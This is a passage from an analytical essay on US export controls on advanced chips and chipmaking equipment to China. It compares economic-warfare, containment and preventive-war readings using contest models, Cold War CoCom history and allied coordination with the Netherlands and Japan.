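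The two controls also support each other. If American officials blocked chip sales but allowed sales of chipmaking machines, China could soon make the chips itself. If they blocked the machines but allowed chip sales, Chinese chip factories would have fewer customers and less reason to improve, but Chinese AI companies could buy all the compute they could afford.

Services can be even harder to replace than machines. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, from delivering compressors for a Soviet gas pipeline, but the French government ordered the subsidiary to deliver them. According to Kierzkowski, Washington halted the subsidiary's operations by making the parent company stop sending it data from Dallas by telephone and satellite. Chipmaking machines also need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers,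 so a supplier's government can affect machines that China has already bought.

The remote-access rule exempts recommendation systems, so Førland's test also counts against reading the chip controls as pure economic warfare. If resources can move between uses, a Chinese shop that rents chips in Malaysia to run its recommendations frees chips at home for other work. A government that consistently followed the economists' logic would have refused the exemption.

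### How a trade network becomes a weapon

Schelling and Førland wrote mainly about one bloc refusing to sell to another. The United States makes few of the world's most advanced chips and no EUV machines, so its power over the trade needs explaining. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, attribute such power to the shape of economic networks.

Farrell and Newman argue that economic networks usually concentrate power in a few hubs that nearly everyone uses. A new bank joins the payment system that most other banks already use. A firm at the centre of a network learns from more customers than its competitors do, and so attracts still more. Liberal theorists of globalisation, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had instead expected trade to make countries depend on each other and power to spread out as the gaps in the network filled. A government with legal authority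 over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A state with authority over a hub also needs institutions that can use it. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers, is based in Belgium, but the European Union's financial regulation was so fragmented that the EU could use SWIFT as a weapon only when all its members agreed. The United States had the Treasury's sanctions office and a set of laws written after September 2001. In the chip trade, BIS has the role of the sanctions office, and the foreign direct product rule extends its authority to hubs in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

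*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as exploiting one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition fits coercion better than it fits the 2022 chip controls, which did not open a negotiation. Farrell and Newman's own account is broader and includes denying an adversary access. The theory explains where the power to deny access comes from, but not what a government wants to do with it.

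Fishman gives three conditions for a real chokepoint. One country or a group of close allies must hold a near monopoly, the target must have no substitute in the short term, and cutting off supply must hurt the target far more than the sender. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85 per cent, which easily meets the first condition. The second is more doubtful for finished chips because China can use older, slower ones, and the third depends on how badly Nvidia needs Chinese customers. EUV machines meet the first two conditions almost perfectly. They also meet the third for Washington, since the cost of withholding them falls mainly on ASML, though the Dutch government may disagree.

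Farrell and Newman are least certain about how long such power lasts. They describe networks as enduring but not immutable, because countries stay in them only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. When the United States cut off ZTE in 2018, they write, the Chinese government seems to have reconsidered its whole reliance on foreign chips. So China had already started looking for substitutes when the October 2022 controls arrived four years later, and not everything Chinese chipmakers have done since is a result of those controls.

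### Why running faster may not be enough

Shortly after the October 2022 rules, the historian Hal Brands made the best-known case for accepting all this as policy. In *Biden's Chip Limits on China Mark a War of High-Tech Attrition*, he wrote that the United States could not win the competition "simply by running faster; it must also slow Beijing down." Biden's team had once hoped to outcompete China by investing at home. Brands thought those investments necessary, but they did not stop Chinese firms from buying advanced foreign chips and machines almost without restriction and using them to support China's military and domestic surveillance.

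This argument is better than it may first seem. If American companies invent a faster chip and sell it to everyone, China advances along with the United States. Innovation widens the American lead only if the United States keeps some of the gain to itself, and in an industry that depends on exports, it may keep very little.

Brands also wrote openly that the United States was trying to hinder China's economic dynamism as well as its military, because advanced chips power the whole of a modern economy. He considered this normal, since a great power can hardly check a rival without also hurting its economy. Merton disagrees about the purpose, pointing out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 refers to preserving American military superiority. The two accounts are compatible if the goal is military and the method is economic, which is how Førland described CoCom.

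Brands used "containment" and "attrition" for the same policy. "Attrition" is more precise, because his argument concerns how fast each side's resources run down.

### A contest over a prize

Economists call a competition a "contest" when each side spends money to improve its chance of winning. A simple contest shows what Brands's argument requires. Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth V to each, perhaps the power that comes with leading in AI. A builds x units of compute at a cost of a per unit, and B builds y units at a cost of b per unit. A's chance of winning is its share of the total compute, x/(x + y).

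A chooses x to make its expected winnings, minus its spending, as large as possible:

V·x/(x + y) − a·x

It keeps building until one more unit adds as much to its expected winnings as the unit costs. B does the same, which gives two conditions:

V·y/(x + y)² = a

V·x/(x + y)² = b

Adding them gives x + y = V/(a + b), and putting this back into each gives

x = Vb/(a + b)²

y = Va/(a + b)²

A therefore wins with probability b/(a + b), and its net gain, after paying for what it built, is V·b²/(a + b)². The table shows what each side builds and A's net gain in four cases, all as fractions of V.

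| Case | a | b | A builds | B builds | A's chance of winning | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 in 2 | 0.25 |
| A's controls double B's cost | 1 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 2 in 3 | 0.444 |
| A halves its own cost | 0.5 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 2 in 3 | 0.444 |
| Each side doubles the other's cost | 2 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 in 2 | 0.25 |

When A's controls double B's cost of building, B builds less than half as much as before. A also builds slightly less, because an extra unit adds less to its chances against a weaker rival. Each side spends 0.222V instead of 0.25V. A wins more often and spends less, which is why denial is so tempting for a country that can manage it. B's net gain falls from 0.25V to 0.111V.

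A can get the same odds by halving its own costs, but both sides then build twice as much as they do under denial, and B has 0.222V of compute instead of 0.111V. Officials who worry about China's absolute capabilities would still prefer denial.

Brands's argument can be stated precisely in this model. If A halves its costs by inventing a better chip and then sells the chip to B at the same price, both costs fall to 0.5. The odds return to even and A's net gain returns to 0.25V. Each side now builds 0.5V, more than before the invention, but neither is more likely to win.

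Doubling B's cost raises A's net gain by 0.194V, so by Schelling's standard A should accept the controls if the lost sales, enforcement and diplomatic trouble cost it less than that. A's net gain depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the controls double B's cost but raise A's by a tenth, perhaps because chip companies have less revenue to spend on research, A's net gain is still 0.416V. If they double A's cost too, A gains nothing from the controls.

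### When the rival learns

A country that has to make its own chips gets better at it. Suppose B's cost starts at 2 and falls by 10 per cent a year, while A's stays at 1. After two years B's cost is 1.62, and A's chance of winning has dropped from 67 to 62 per cent. After four years it is 57 per cent. A's advantage disappears after about 6.6 years, and if the trend continues, B moves ahead.

If B's cost falls by 20 per cent a year, the advantage lasts about three years; at 5 per cent, it lasts thirteen and a half. This is the argument for controlling machines as well as chips, since a factory with poor equipment reduces its costs slowly. A's own progress matters just as much. If both countries' costs fall by 10 per cent a year and B cannot buy the results of A's progress, the ratio stays at two to one indefinitely.

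B also builds more every year as it learns, from 0.111V at the start to 0.25V when the advantage has gone. China's chip industry can therefore grow even while the controls are working. The controls work if the industry grows more slowly than it would have without them, but nobody can observe that difference directly.

Whether 6.6 years is long depends on when someone wins the prize. If the decisive period in AI comes within the first two or three years, A competes at close to its best odds, and it hardly matters that B catches up later. If the competition goes on for decades, with a new prize each year, the controls help A for only the first few years. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021) concludes from the literature on earlier controls that they delay a rival but do not stop it for good. People who expect very powerful AI soon will value a delay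 more than people who do not.

### What economists know about hurting competitors

The economic warfare view resembles an older argument about companies. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a dominant firm may do better by raising its competitors' costs than by undercutting their prices. A price war loses money from the first day and pays only if the competitor eventually leaves the market, whereas a competitor with higher costs sells less at once, even if it stays. A firm might buy up a scarce input, or support an industry-wide wage agreement that hurts competitors who use more labour. The wage agreement also raises the firm's own costs, but it can still pay if the competitors' costs rise by more.

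Chip controls likewise do not have to drive China out of AI to be worth having. Under competition law, though, a court can stop a company that corners an input to hurt its competitors. No court has that kind of power over the American government, so China has to rely on what it can do for itself.

Kai Konrad argued in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000) that sabotage makes most sense when there are few contestants, because the saboteur alone spends resources to weaken a rival, but every other contestant benefits too. If the United States and China are the only serious competitors in AI, Washington keeps nearly all the gain from slowing China. If others, such as Europe or the Gulf states, became real contenders, they would share in the gain without contributing. Some of the cost already falls on Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies, which also lose Chinese customers, and their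 governments do not necessarily value an American lead as much as Americans do.

### Where the model could mislead

The contest model assumes the prize is worth the same whatever A does. But being cut off may persuade Chinese leaders that AI and chips matter more than they had thought. If the controls double both B's cost and the value B places on the prize, B builds 0.25V again and the odds return to even. B then spends twice as much as it did before the controls, but A gains no advantage. Richardson's equations show a similar risk from anger, and in both models the outcome depends on how Chinese leaders react, which no formula can determine.

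The table assumes that both sides decide at the same time, but the order of moves matters too. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses models in which one side acts first and the other responds, with the United States using its present advantage in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. In the contest above, letting A build first changes nothing if costs are equal. But if B's cost is twice A's, A does best by building 0.5V, twice what it would build without the controls, and B then builds nothing. So the expectation that denial will reduce building on both sides depends on the order of moves, and enormous American spending on data centres would not by itself refute the economic warfare view.

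Some of the model's omissions matter more for AI. It leaves out the money that companies earn from their data centres. It also treats compute as the only thing that matters, so it ignores better algorithms, which can get more from each chip and which export controls cannot block. It gives B only one way to obtain compute, at a cost that A controls.

That last assumption is the easiest to correct. If smugglers will deliver restricted chips at 50 per cent above the normal price, B pays no more than 1.5 for as many chips as they can supply, however expensive its own factories are. This lowers A's chance of winning from 67 per cent to 60. Enforcement improves A's odds only by making smuggling slower, riskier or more expensive, and once smuggling costs more than making chips at home, further enforcement helps A very little.

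### What an economic war would look like

If the controls are economic warfare, we would expect China to resist them about as much as other targets have. Broadberry and Harrison found that governments which attacked an economy generally expected the other side to give in or suffer, but it rarely chose either. Instead, it economised, made substitutes, traded through third countries, found new allies or struck back. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, adds that broad restrictions give the target a particularly strong reason to develop its own technology. We would therefore expect Chinese companies to be buying domestic chips they would have rejected in 2021, and Chinese chip factories to be accepting machines that are not yet good enough. Evasion should also grow, and black-market prices for restricted chips should reflect its cost.

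Damage to an economy under attack may not show for a while. In 1943 Allied bombers destroyed half of Germany's ball-bearing industry at Schweinfurt, with no visible effect on German arms production. The economist Mançur Olson later explained that Germany had large stocks of bearings and many uses for them that could wait, so it kept what remained for the uses that could not. Chinese firms that are short of chips can likewise train their best model first and leave the shopping assistant until later. We could therefore learn little from a strong Chinese model about how much the shortage had harmed lower-priority uses.

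Broadberry and Harrison call this shifting of costs onto civilians the displacement effect, and it complicates the official rationale. If the Chinese state gives the People's Liberation Army priority for scarce chips, the armed forces will be the last to feel a shortage that American officials created because of them. The costs still build up as stocks and easy substitutes run out, so economic pressure weakens a country's future strength more than its present strength and is of little use in a crisis that lasts only a month.

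On this view, we should expect the list of controlled goods to grow. Førland describes how the lists of prohibited goods in earlier wars grew until, by the Second World War, they covered practically everything, because every good can be of some use in a war. Substitution also lengthens the list, since each new workaround gives officials another thing to restrict. The extension of controls from chips and machines to memory and then to rented computing power fits this pattern well. Fishman thinks tightening controls gradually is a poor approach because it gives the target time to adapt between steps. A government fighting an economic war efficiently would have imposed the widest controls at the start. Kline and Hwang point to the opposite risk, that officials keep goods on the list long after everyone can buy them elsewhere.

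China should also look for chokepoints it can use, as it has with rare earths. In the table, a counter-embargo that doubles A's cost returns the odds to even, as they were before the first embargo, but leaves each side with half its original compute. Both sides lose whatever good the missing computers would have done. A country that expects a counter-embargo should include it among the drawbacks that Schelling wanted weighed in advance.

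On the economic warfare view, the controls should be judged by how much more a unit of useful computing costs a Chinese developer than an American one, and by what the controls cost American and allied firms. They are working if Chinese developers have to spend, say, three times as much to match the best American models. They have stopped working once Chinese factories can make comparable chips at comparable prices, even if BIS still refuses every licence. An arms race theorist would instead compare the two countries' stocks of chips, and a diplomat who wanted to coerce China would watch for concessions.

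## The containment view: a long effort that depends on allies

Chinese leaders call American policy containment. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-around containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Six months later, in Hanoi, President Biden said, "I don't want to contain China," and added that he wanted the country to succeed economically as long as it followed the rules. Sullivan had already rejected another Chinese phrase, "technology blockade", in his Brookings speech.

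The two presidents were partly talking about different things. Xi's phrase covers American alliances and bases as well as trade restrictions, whereas Biden was denying that he wanted China to stay poor. An American president can be happy for China to sell more cars and still want it to have less computing power. If containment means limiting a rival's power and reach over a long period without fighting it, Biden's denial does not settle whether the chip controls are part of containment.

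### What Kennan meant

The American diplomat George Kennan made the word "containment" famous in 1947, in an unsigned article for *Foreign Affairs*. He called for a "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment" of Soviet expansion, and expected it to lead eventually to "the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". He thought the Soviet system's weaknesses would undermine it in time, and that the West could wait for this if it kept resisting Soviet expansion and kept its own societies healthy.

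Kennan cared a great deal about economic recovery in western Europe and Japan, and later complained that officials had turned his idea into a mainly military policy. In *Compound Containment*, the political scientist Dong Jung Kim (2022) notes that scholars and officials never agreed on exactly what "containment" meant. Most came to understand it as using military means to stop another great power from expanding, by stationing capable forces nearby and forming alliances with its neighbours.

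Economic containment is meant to last longer than a wartime blockade. In the First World War the Allies tried to stop nearly all of Germany's seaborne trade, including food, and ended the blockade in July 1919, after Germany signed the peace treaty. CoCom lasted 45 years, during which its members sold the Soviet bloc grain and many ordinary industrial goods. They expected to live alongside the Soviet Union for a long time, so they needed an embargo that their own companies could tolerate.

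Containment can include economic warfare, but it also involves armies and alliances. It depends on some idea of why the rival will weaken or change. If the rival learns to make what it used to import, as in the contest model, waiting helps the rival. Kennan's patience made sense only if Soviet weaknesses would grow faster than the Soviet ability to do without the West.

### When a leading power cuts off trade

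Leading powers sometimes keep trading with a country that their navies are preparing to fight, and Kim wanted to explain why they sometimes stop. He calls it "compound containment" when a power adds economic restrictions to military containment. The restrictions are meant to shrink the economy that pays for the rival's forces, and the power can impose them without making any demands.

Kim starts with a leading power that has already moved forces towards a challenger and strengthened its alliances nearby. The two countries still trade, and the challenger gains more because a smaller, less developed economy usually has more to learn. The leading power's government would like to end this advantage, but cutting off trade would also hurt its own economy. Its decision therefore depends on which country could more easily find "alternative economic partners", other countries that could supply or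 buy most of what the rival did.

Suppose trade between the United States and China adds 2 units a year to the American economy and 5 to the Chinese one, a difference of 3 in China's favour. Suppose also that if Washington ends the trade, a country with good alternatives keeps 80 per cent of its gain and a country without them keeps 20 per cent.

| Who has good alternatives | The US keeps | China keeps | China's advantage (3 before) | What Kim expects Washington to do |
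|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the US | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 | Restrict trade |
| Neither | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Restrict trade |
| Both | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | Little reason to act |
| Only China | 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | Keep trading |

If only China has alternatives, ending the trade weakens the American position, even though China had been gaining more from it. If neither country has alternatives, the United States narrows the gap but gives up most of its own gain. Kim thought this second case unrealistic in a modern economy with many centres of production.

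Kim's historical cases mostly follow the pattern. Between 1898 and 1914, Britain built battleships against Germany while still trading with it, because Britain's leading industries could not easily take their business elsewhere and Germany's could. The United States cut off trade with Japan between 1939 and 1941 and with the Soviet Union between 1947 and 1950, when the United States had other trading partners and its rivals had few. President Carter restricted Soviet trade after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but Kim finds that Ronald Reagan largely did not, because his administration judged the alternatives differently. Reagan did impose the pipeline sanctions, but he withdrew them within a year and had already lifted Carter's grain embargo.

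There are only a few cases, and a historian who knows what a government decided may let that knowledge shape their judgment of the alternatives. The Japanese case is also weak evidence about a policy meant to last for decades, because Japan and the United States were at war by the end of 1941.

### China under Obama, and chips since

Between 2009 and 2016, the Obama administration moved forces to the western Pacific but did not try to reduce China's trade. Kim finds the United States was in the weakest position in the table. Its manufacturers relied on Chinese factories to compete with European and Japanese firms, and other low-wage countries could not yet do the same work. American-owned companies in China sold about $127 billion of goods to unaffiliated local customers in 2012, roughly ten times what they sent to their parent companies.

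China, on the other hand, could have bought most of its American imports elsewhere. In 2015 it bought $116 billion of goods from the United States and $177 billion from the European Union, and apart from some raw materials, both sold it much the same kinds of goods. The internal documents are still closed, and Kim accepts that American leaders may simply have believed that trade would make China more peaceful.

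Kim also denies that Donald Trump's trade war was compound containment. He classifies the tariffs as economic diplomacy because Trump wanted China to change trade and currency policies that Trump considered unfair.

Advanced chips alone now seem to largely meet Kim's condition. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has no foreign supplier of the same quality, because the other leading designers are also American, whereas Nvidia has other customers while chips are scarce. EUV machines meet the condition even more fully, although the Dutch rather than the Americans lose most of the sales.

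But Kim looks at all the major exchanges between two countries, not just one product, because he argues that any trade that makes a rival richer can also make it stronger. By that standard the chip controls fall well short of compound containment, because the United States and China still trade in most other goods. His test would also have to include what China could withhold in return, such as some refined rare earths for which American manufacturers have few other suppliers. Taken together, chips and rare earths look like the case Kim thought unrealistic, in which neither country has good alternatives.

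The chip trade also raises a problem for Kim's theory, which treats the supply of alternative partners as a feature of the world economy that a leading power mostly cannot change. American officials have used the foreign direct product rule to remove some of China's alternatives, and they have persuaded other governments to remove more. Kim doubted that large economies would give up Chinese business at Washington's request. He may still be right about trade in general, but cutting China off from a few kinds of machine takes the cooperation of only two or three governments.

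### Why Japan met competition instead

A leading power can contain an economic rival by holding back its economy or technology, or compete with it by trying to outdo it in trade or innovation.

In the 1980s the United States responded to Japan's chip industry with competition. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and many Americans feared that Japan would dominate the whole industry. In 1986 the Reagan administration negotiated an agreement under which Japan would stop selling chips below cost and buy more foreign ones. When American officials decided that Japan was not complying, they put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Congress also helped pay for Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. But the United States did not try to cut Japan's chip factories off from American technology.

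Japan was an ally that hosted American troops and relied on American protection. A richer Japan might put Intel out of the memory business, but nobody in the Pentagon expected to fight it, and American forces used Japanese components. Japan could also meet American demands. Containment therefore required more than a threat to American leadership in chips. The United States also had to see the country as a possible enemy, as it saw China by October 2022.

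Washington's chip controls now come close to containing China's technology, while the CHIPS Act and most of Trump's tariffs are forms of competition. Officials may be able to sincerely deny containing China because they are thinking of the whole relationship, and containment is only part of it.

### Companies that help and companies that resist

Containment depends on companies obeying government controls, and because it lasts decades, they have time to find ways around them. Chen and Evers (2023), in *Wars without Gun Smoke*, argue that a company's reaction depends on its place in the global supply chain. Companies in the leading power tend to do the most profitable work, so they lose from restrictions and oppose them. Those in the rising power tend to do less profitable work and gain if their government helps them move into more profitable work.

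American firms that design chips without making them capture 54 per cent of the value added in production and earn almost five times as much revenue as the Chinese businesses that package, assemble and test them, according to *Why the United States Is Losing the Tech War With China* (Evers, 2024). Chinese manufacturers buy nearly 60 per cent of the world's chips. An American designer that stops selling to China therefore loses a good part of its market, while a Chinese firm that packages chips for thin margins has much to gain from a subsidised attempt to make them.

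Evers counts Nvidia's redesigned chips for China as resistance and gives other examples. Applied Materials allegedly sent equipment to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, through South Korea. KLA, which makes inspection machines, planned to "de-Americanize" its operations if the sanctions became stricter. In China, funds backed by the cities of Shenzhen and Guangzhou helped Huawei build a network of suppliers, and SMIC offered large salaries and stock options to hire engineers from abroad.

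Evers's evidence does not fully support his conclusion that the United States is likely to lose. Nvidia redesigned its chips because it could not sell the better ones, so it was resisting within limits that the government had set. American companies also disagree among themselves. Micron benefits if Chinese memory makers cannot buy good machines. Not all Chinese firms gain from self-reliance either, since a company training a language model would rather have Nvidia's chips than be an early customer for Huawei's.

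The argument is more persuasive about the long run. Nvidia will lobby against the controls every year, while the officials who wrote them move on to other jobs. The argument also applies to ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose work is highly profitable and whose governments have less reason than Washington to hold China back.

### CoCom's growing lists

CoCom is the longest test so far of whether a coalition can keep technology from a great power. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno draw mostly discouraging lessons from it. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members, eventually seventeen countries, met in Paris and negotiated lists of goods that none of them was supposed to sell.

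The lists tended to grow. Members had agreed to withhold military technology and allow other trade, but a modern army draws on the whole economy. In 1976 an American report argued that products mattered less than the knowledge needed to design and make them. That reasoning had no obvious limit, and the report even proposed controlling ordinary commercial computers because using them might prepare Soviet citizens for more advanced technology.

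Crises lengthened the lists. Soviet units invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, and the sale of machinery that had seemed harmless became a scandal. Presidents also used the controls to punish the Soviet Union for putting dissidents on trial and for events in Poland. The allies objected because they had agreed to an embargo on military technology, not to a general tool of American foreign policy. Members of Congress found it safer to demand another restriction than to defend a sale. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

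Lind and Mastanduno see the same pressures on the "small yard" that Sullivan promised for China. A former Biden official told them that he fought every day to limit its size. The pressure to expand it comes from Chinese companies' ties to the state and from members of Congress competing to seem tough.

### What the Soviets got anyway

In 1963 the KGB set up a unit called Directorate T to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s it had about a thousand officers around the world, including some sixty at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

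The Soviet Union could also buy restricted goods legally. CoCom members could ask for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s these numbered in the thousands each year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets grinding machines for precision ball bearings, which probably helped make Soviet missiles more accurate. As Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

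The most notorious sale came to light in 1987, when American analysts found that Soviet submarine propellers had become much quieter. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, had sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling equipment, which ended up at a Leningrad shipyard. Every member that broke the rules gave the others a reason to do so. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. The French government said that its own sale was only slightly above the limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

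Lind and Mastanduno still find some evidence that the embargo worked. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet imports of technology, thought CoCom had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military development. But the Pentagon later calculated that between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years.

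These estimates deserve some caution, because Mountain was judging a programme he had run, the Pentagon's later figures supported its case for stricter controls, and nobody could observe how the Soviet Union would have done with free access to Western chips. Still, even a two-year delay has some value in a contest over submarines and missiles, and CoCom cost its members little, since the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about a tenth of their trade.

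Lind and Mastanduno attribute most of the Soviet lag to the Soviet economy. Factory managers had quotas to meet, so trying a new process could only get them into trouble. By the time engineers had copied a Western chip plant, Western firms were using newer technology. British exporters of chemical equipment once had to rewrite their instructions to tell Soviet workers which way to turn a valve, and how many times. So Kennan was right that the Soviet system would weaken, and the embargo benefited from a weakness it had not caused.

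### An earlier embargo on China

The United States has tried to contain China before. Richard Gray, in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, describes how American officials at first favoured light trade restrictions. In 1949 they hoped that trade with Japan and the West would help draw Communist China away from Moscow, and feared that severe restrictions would push it closer. They also doubted that Britain, which had Hong Kong to consider, would adopt such restrictions.

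The Korean War changed this, and in 1952 CoCom's members adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, known as the "China differential". Under heavy American pressure, Japan gave up much of the trade with China that it badly needed. After the armistice of 1953 the allies saw less reason to forgo this trade, and they abandoned the differential in 1957. That June the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were still defending it as a way to "retard" China's industrial growth.

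The embargo may have helped to split the Communist bloc, though not in the way American officials had planned. It left China dependent on the Soviet Union, which delayed deliveries, refused help with some factories and withdrew all its advisers in 1960. The Soviet share of Chinese trade fell from about 55 per cent in 1952 to 1 per cent in 1970. But the two governments also quarrelled over ideology and leadership of the Communist world, and might well have fallen out without any embargo. Today's controls could have the opposite effect and push China closer to other countries that resent American restrictions.

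### Why China may be harder to hold back

Lind and Mastanduno think today's coalition faces worse conditions than CoCom did. The Soviet army stood in the middle of Germany, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reminded Europeans why they had an alliance. China, by contrast, has no troops near the Netherlands. South Korea and Taiwan are much closer to China, but they fear economic retaliation and worry about being drawn into a war between China and the United States.

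China also matters far more to US allies' trade than the Soviet Union did. It is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and graphite. The chairman of SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, said his company could not recover if it gave up the Chinese market. The Biden administration gave SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC waivers to keep supplying their factories in China, accepting a weaker embargo to hold the coalition together.

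That coalition has no body like CoCom to hold it together. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, lets each member decide what to sell, and Russia is a member. American officials instead negotiate with one government at a time. Chinese firms used the months between the American announcement and the allied ones to stockpile machines and chemicals.

China is also much better than the Soviet Union was at using the foreign technology it gets. It used that technology to build industries that supply about 80 per cent of the world's exports of solar cells and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. Chinese companies sell to demanding customers and compete with each other, so a manager who ignores a better process may lose his business. Lind and Mastanduno think that scarcity may even speed up Chinese innovation. That is possible, but China's success in solar panels is weak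 evidence that it will succeed in lithography, because it scaled up solar production with ready access to foreign equipment, which the controls deny to its chip factories.

Optimists stress that today's most important chipmaking machines come from a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Lind and Mastanduno agree that this concentration favours cooperation, but CoCom had the same advantage, since the United States and its closest allies also held most of the advanced technology during the Cold War. Supporters of the controls also point to equipment shortages and low output of usable chips at Chinese factories, and scholars of weaponized interdependence point to American control of the chokepoints. But the historian Chris Miller says that even the best controls only slow China's progress.

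Some former officials and analysts want to go further and create a successor to CoCom, encouraged by how quickly democracies agreed on controls against Russia in 2022. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. A formal organisation would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides in public, and some might stay out. It could also tempt Washington to add human rights and industrial policy to the agenda, as it did in the Cold War. They would rather keep the arrangement loose and the list of controls short, although the history they recount suggests that it is hard to stop such lists from growing.

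### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The coalition's record on chipmaking machines has so far been better than this pessimism might suggest. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. After talks with Washington in January 2023, Japan began requiring licences that July for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, though it avoided naming China as the target. The Netherlands began requiring them in September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. It took over licensing of two older models in September 2024 and added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

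Neither government acted entirely by choice. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", with the extraterritorial rules as "hammers in the background". In December 2024 BIS again extended its reach over foreign-made equipment, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. Early in 2025 the second Trump administration asked both countries to stop their companies' engineers from servicing machines already in China. Restricting servicing would hurt Chinese factories sooner than banning new sales, but it could also force ASML to break its contracts.

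European governments told their firms to ignore Reagan's pipeline sanctions in 1982. Margaret Thatcher, usually his closest ally, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The Dutch and Japanese governments have instead written export restrictions into their own law. They may have become more worried about China, or they may see that American parts in their firms' machines make American threats more credible than they were in 1982. The reason is hard to tell from outside, but it matters because controls that rest on American threats may not outlast them.

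The delay set back containment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023 and 49 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Part of the increase came from ASML filling a backlog of older orders while customers elsewhere were buying less. But because the machines last for years, Chinese factories also had a strong incentive to buy them before the rules tightened.

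The coalition also has to cope with American exceptions. Washington has asked ASML to give up sales in China, but since January 2026 it has reviewed Nvidia's applications to sell the H200 there case by case. There may be good reasons to treat chips and machines differently, but a Dutch minister could still fairly ask why the American company can keep selling to China. CoCom's exceptions multiplied in much the same way in the 1970s.

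### How long the effort might last

If the controls are containment, they should survive changes of president and party, as the embargo on the Soviet Union did. We should also see American officials willing to accept looser rules to keep the allies on board, but unwilling to trade the most important restrictions for soybeans or minerals. Lind and Mastanduno point out that controls lose their military purpose once they become bargaining chips. Allied support should rise and fall with fear of China, so a crisis over Taiwan would probably do more to unite the coalition than American persuasion, and a few calm years could undo that unity.

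Kennan's theory also implies that the controls should end only when China has become much weaker or has changed. Richard Nixon lifted the earlier embargo sooner than that, in 1971, while Mao Zedong was still in power and the Cultural Revolution was still under way, because he wanted China's help against the Soviet Union and in ending the Vietnam War. By the 1980s, as Richard Gray recounts, the United States was selling weapons to the Chinese military.

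## The prevention view: does slowing a rising rival make war less likely or more?

Kennan could recommend patience because he expected the Soviet Union to weaken. A government that expects its rival to grow stronger will face a more powerful opponent if it waits, so some of its officials may argue for fighting while it is still ahead. If it can slow the rival down instead, the case for war is much weaker. Advocates of prevention short of war therefore see denial as a way to keep the peace.

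The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines preventive war as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in power. He distinguishes it from pre-emption, in which a state attacks because it expects an imminent attack. A state that fears decline can also build weapons, find allies or try to revive its economy. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", but historians have found the preventive motive behind many wars. A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, though Levy cannot think of a war that this motive alone would have caused.

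### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that know roughly who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail. Each side may hide how strong or determined it is to get a better deal, or one side may be unable to make a promise the other can believe, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise moderation, but no court can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand more.

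Unlike the security dilemma, a commitment problem can lead to war even if each side understands the other perfectly. The declining state may fight because it dreads the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon suggests that in 1914 Russia might have wanted to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans. But the promise was not worth making, because everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push harder and that Austria would have to put up with it.

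Suppose that A and B have to divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A war today would settle who gets both and would cost each side 0.1. A is stronger and would win with probability 0.7, so war today is worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3

to A, and 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B. They could both do better by giving A 0.7 of the prize each day, which would leave A with 1.4 and B with 0.6.

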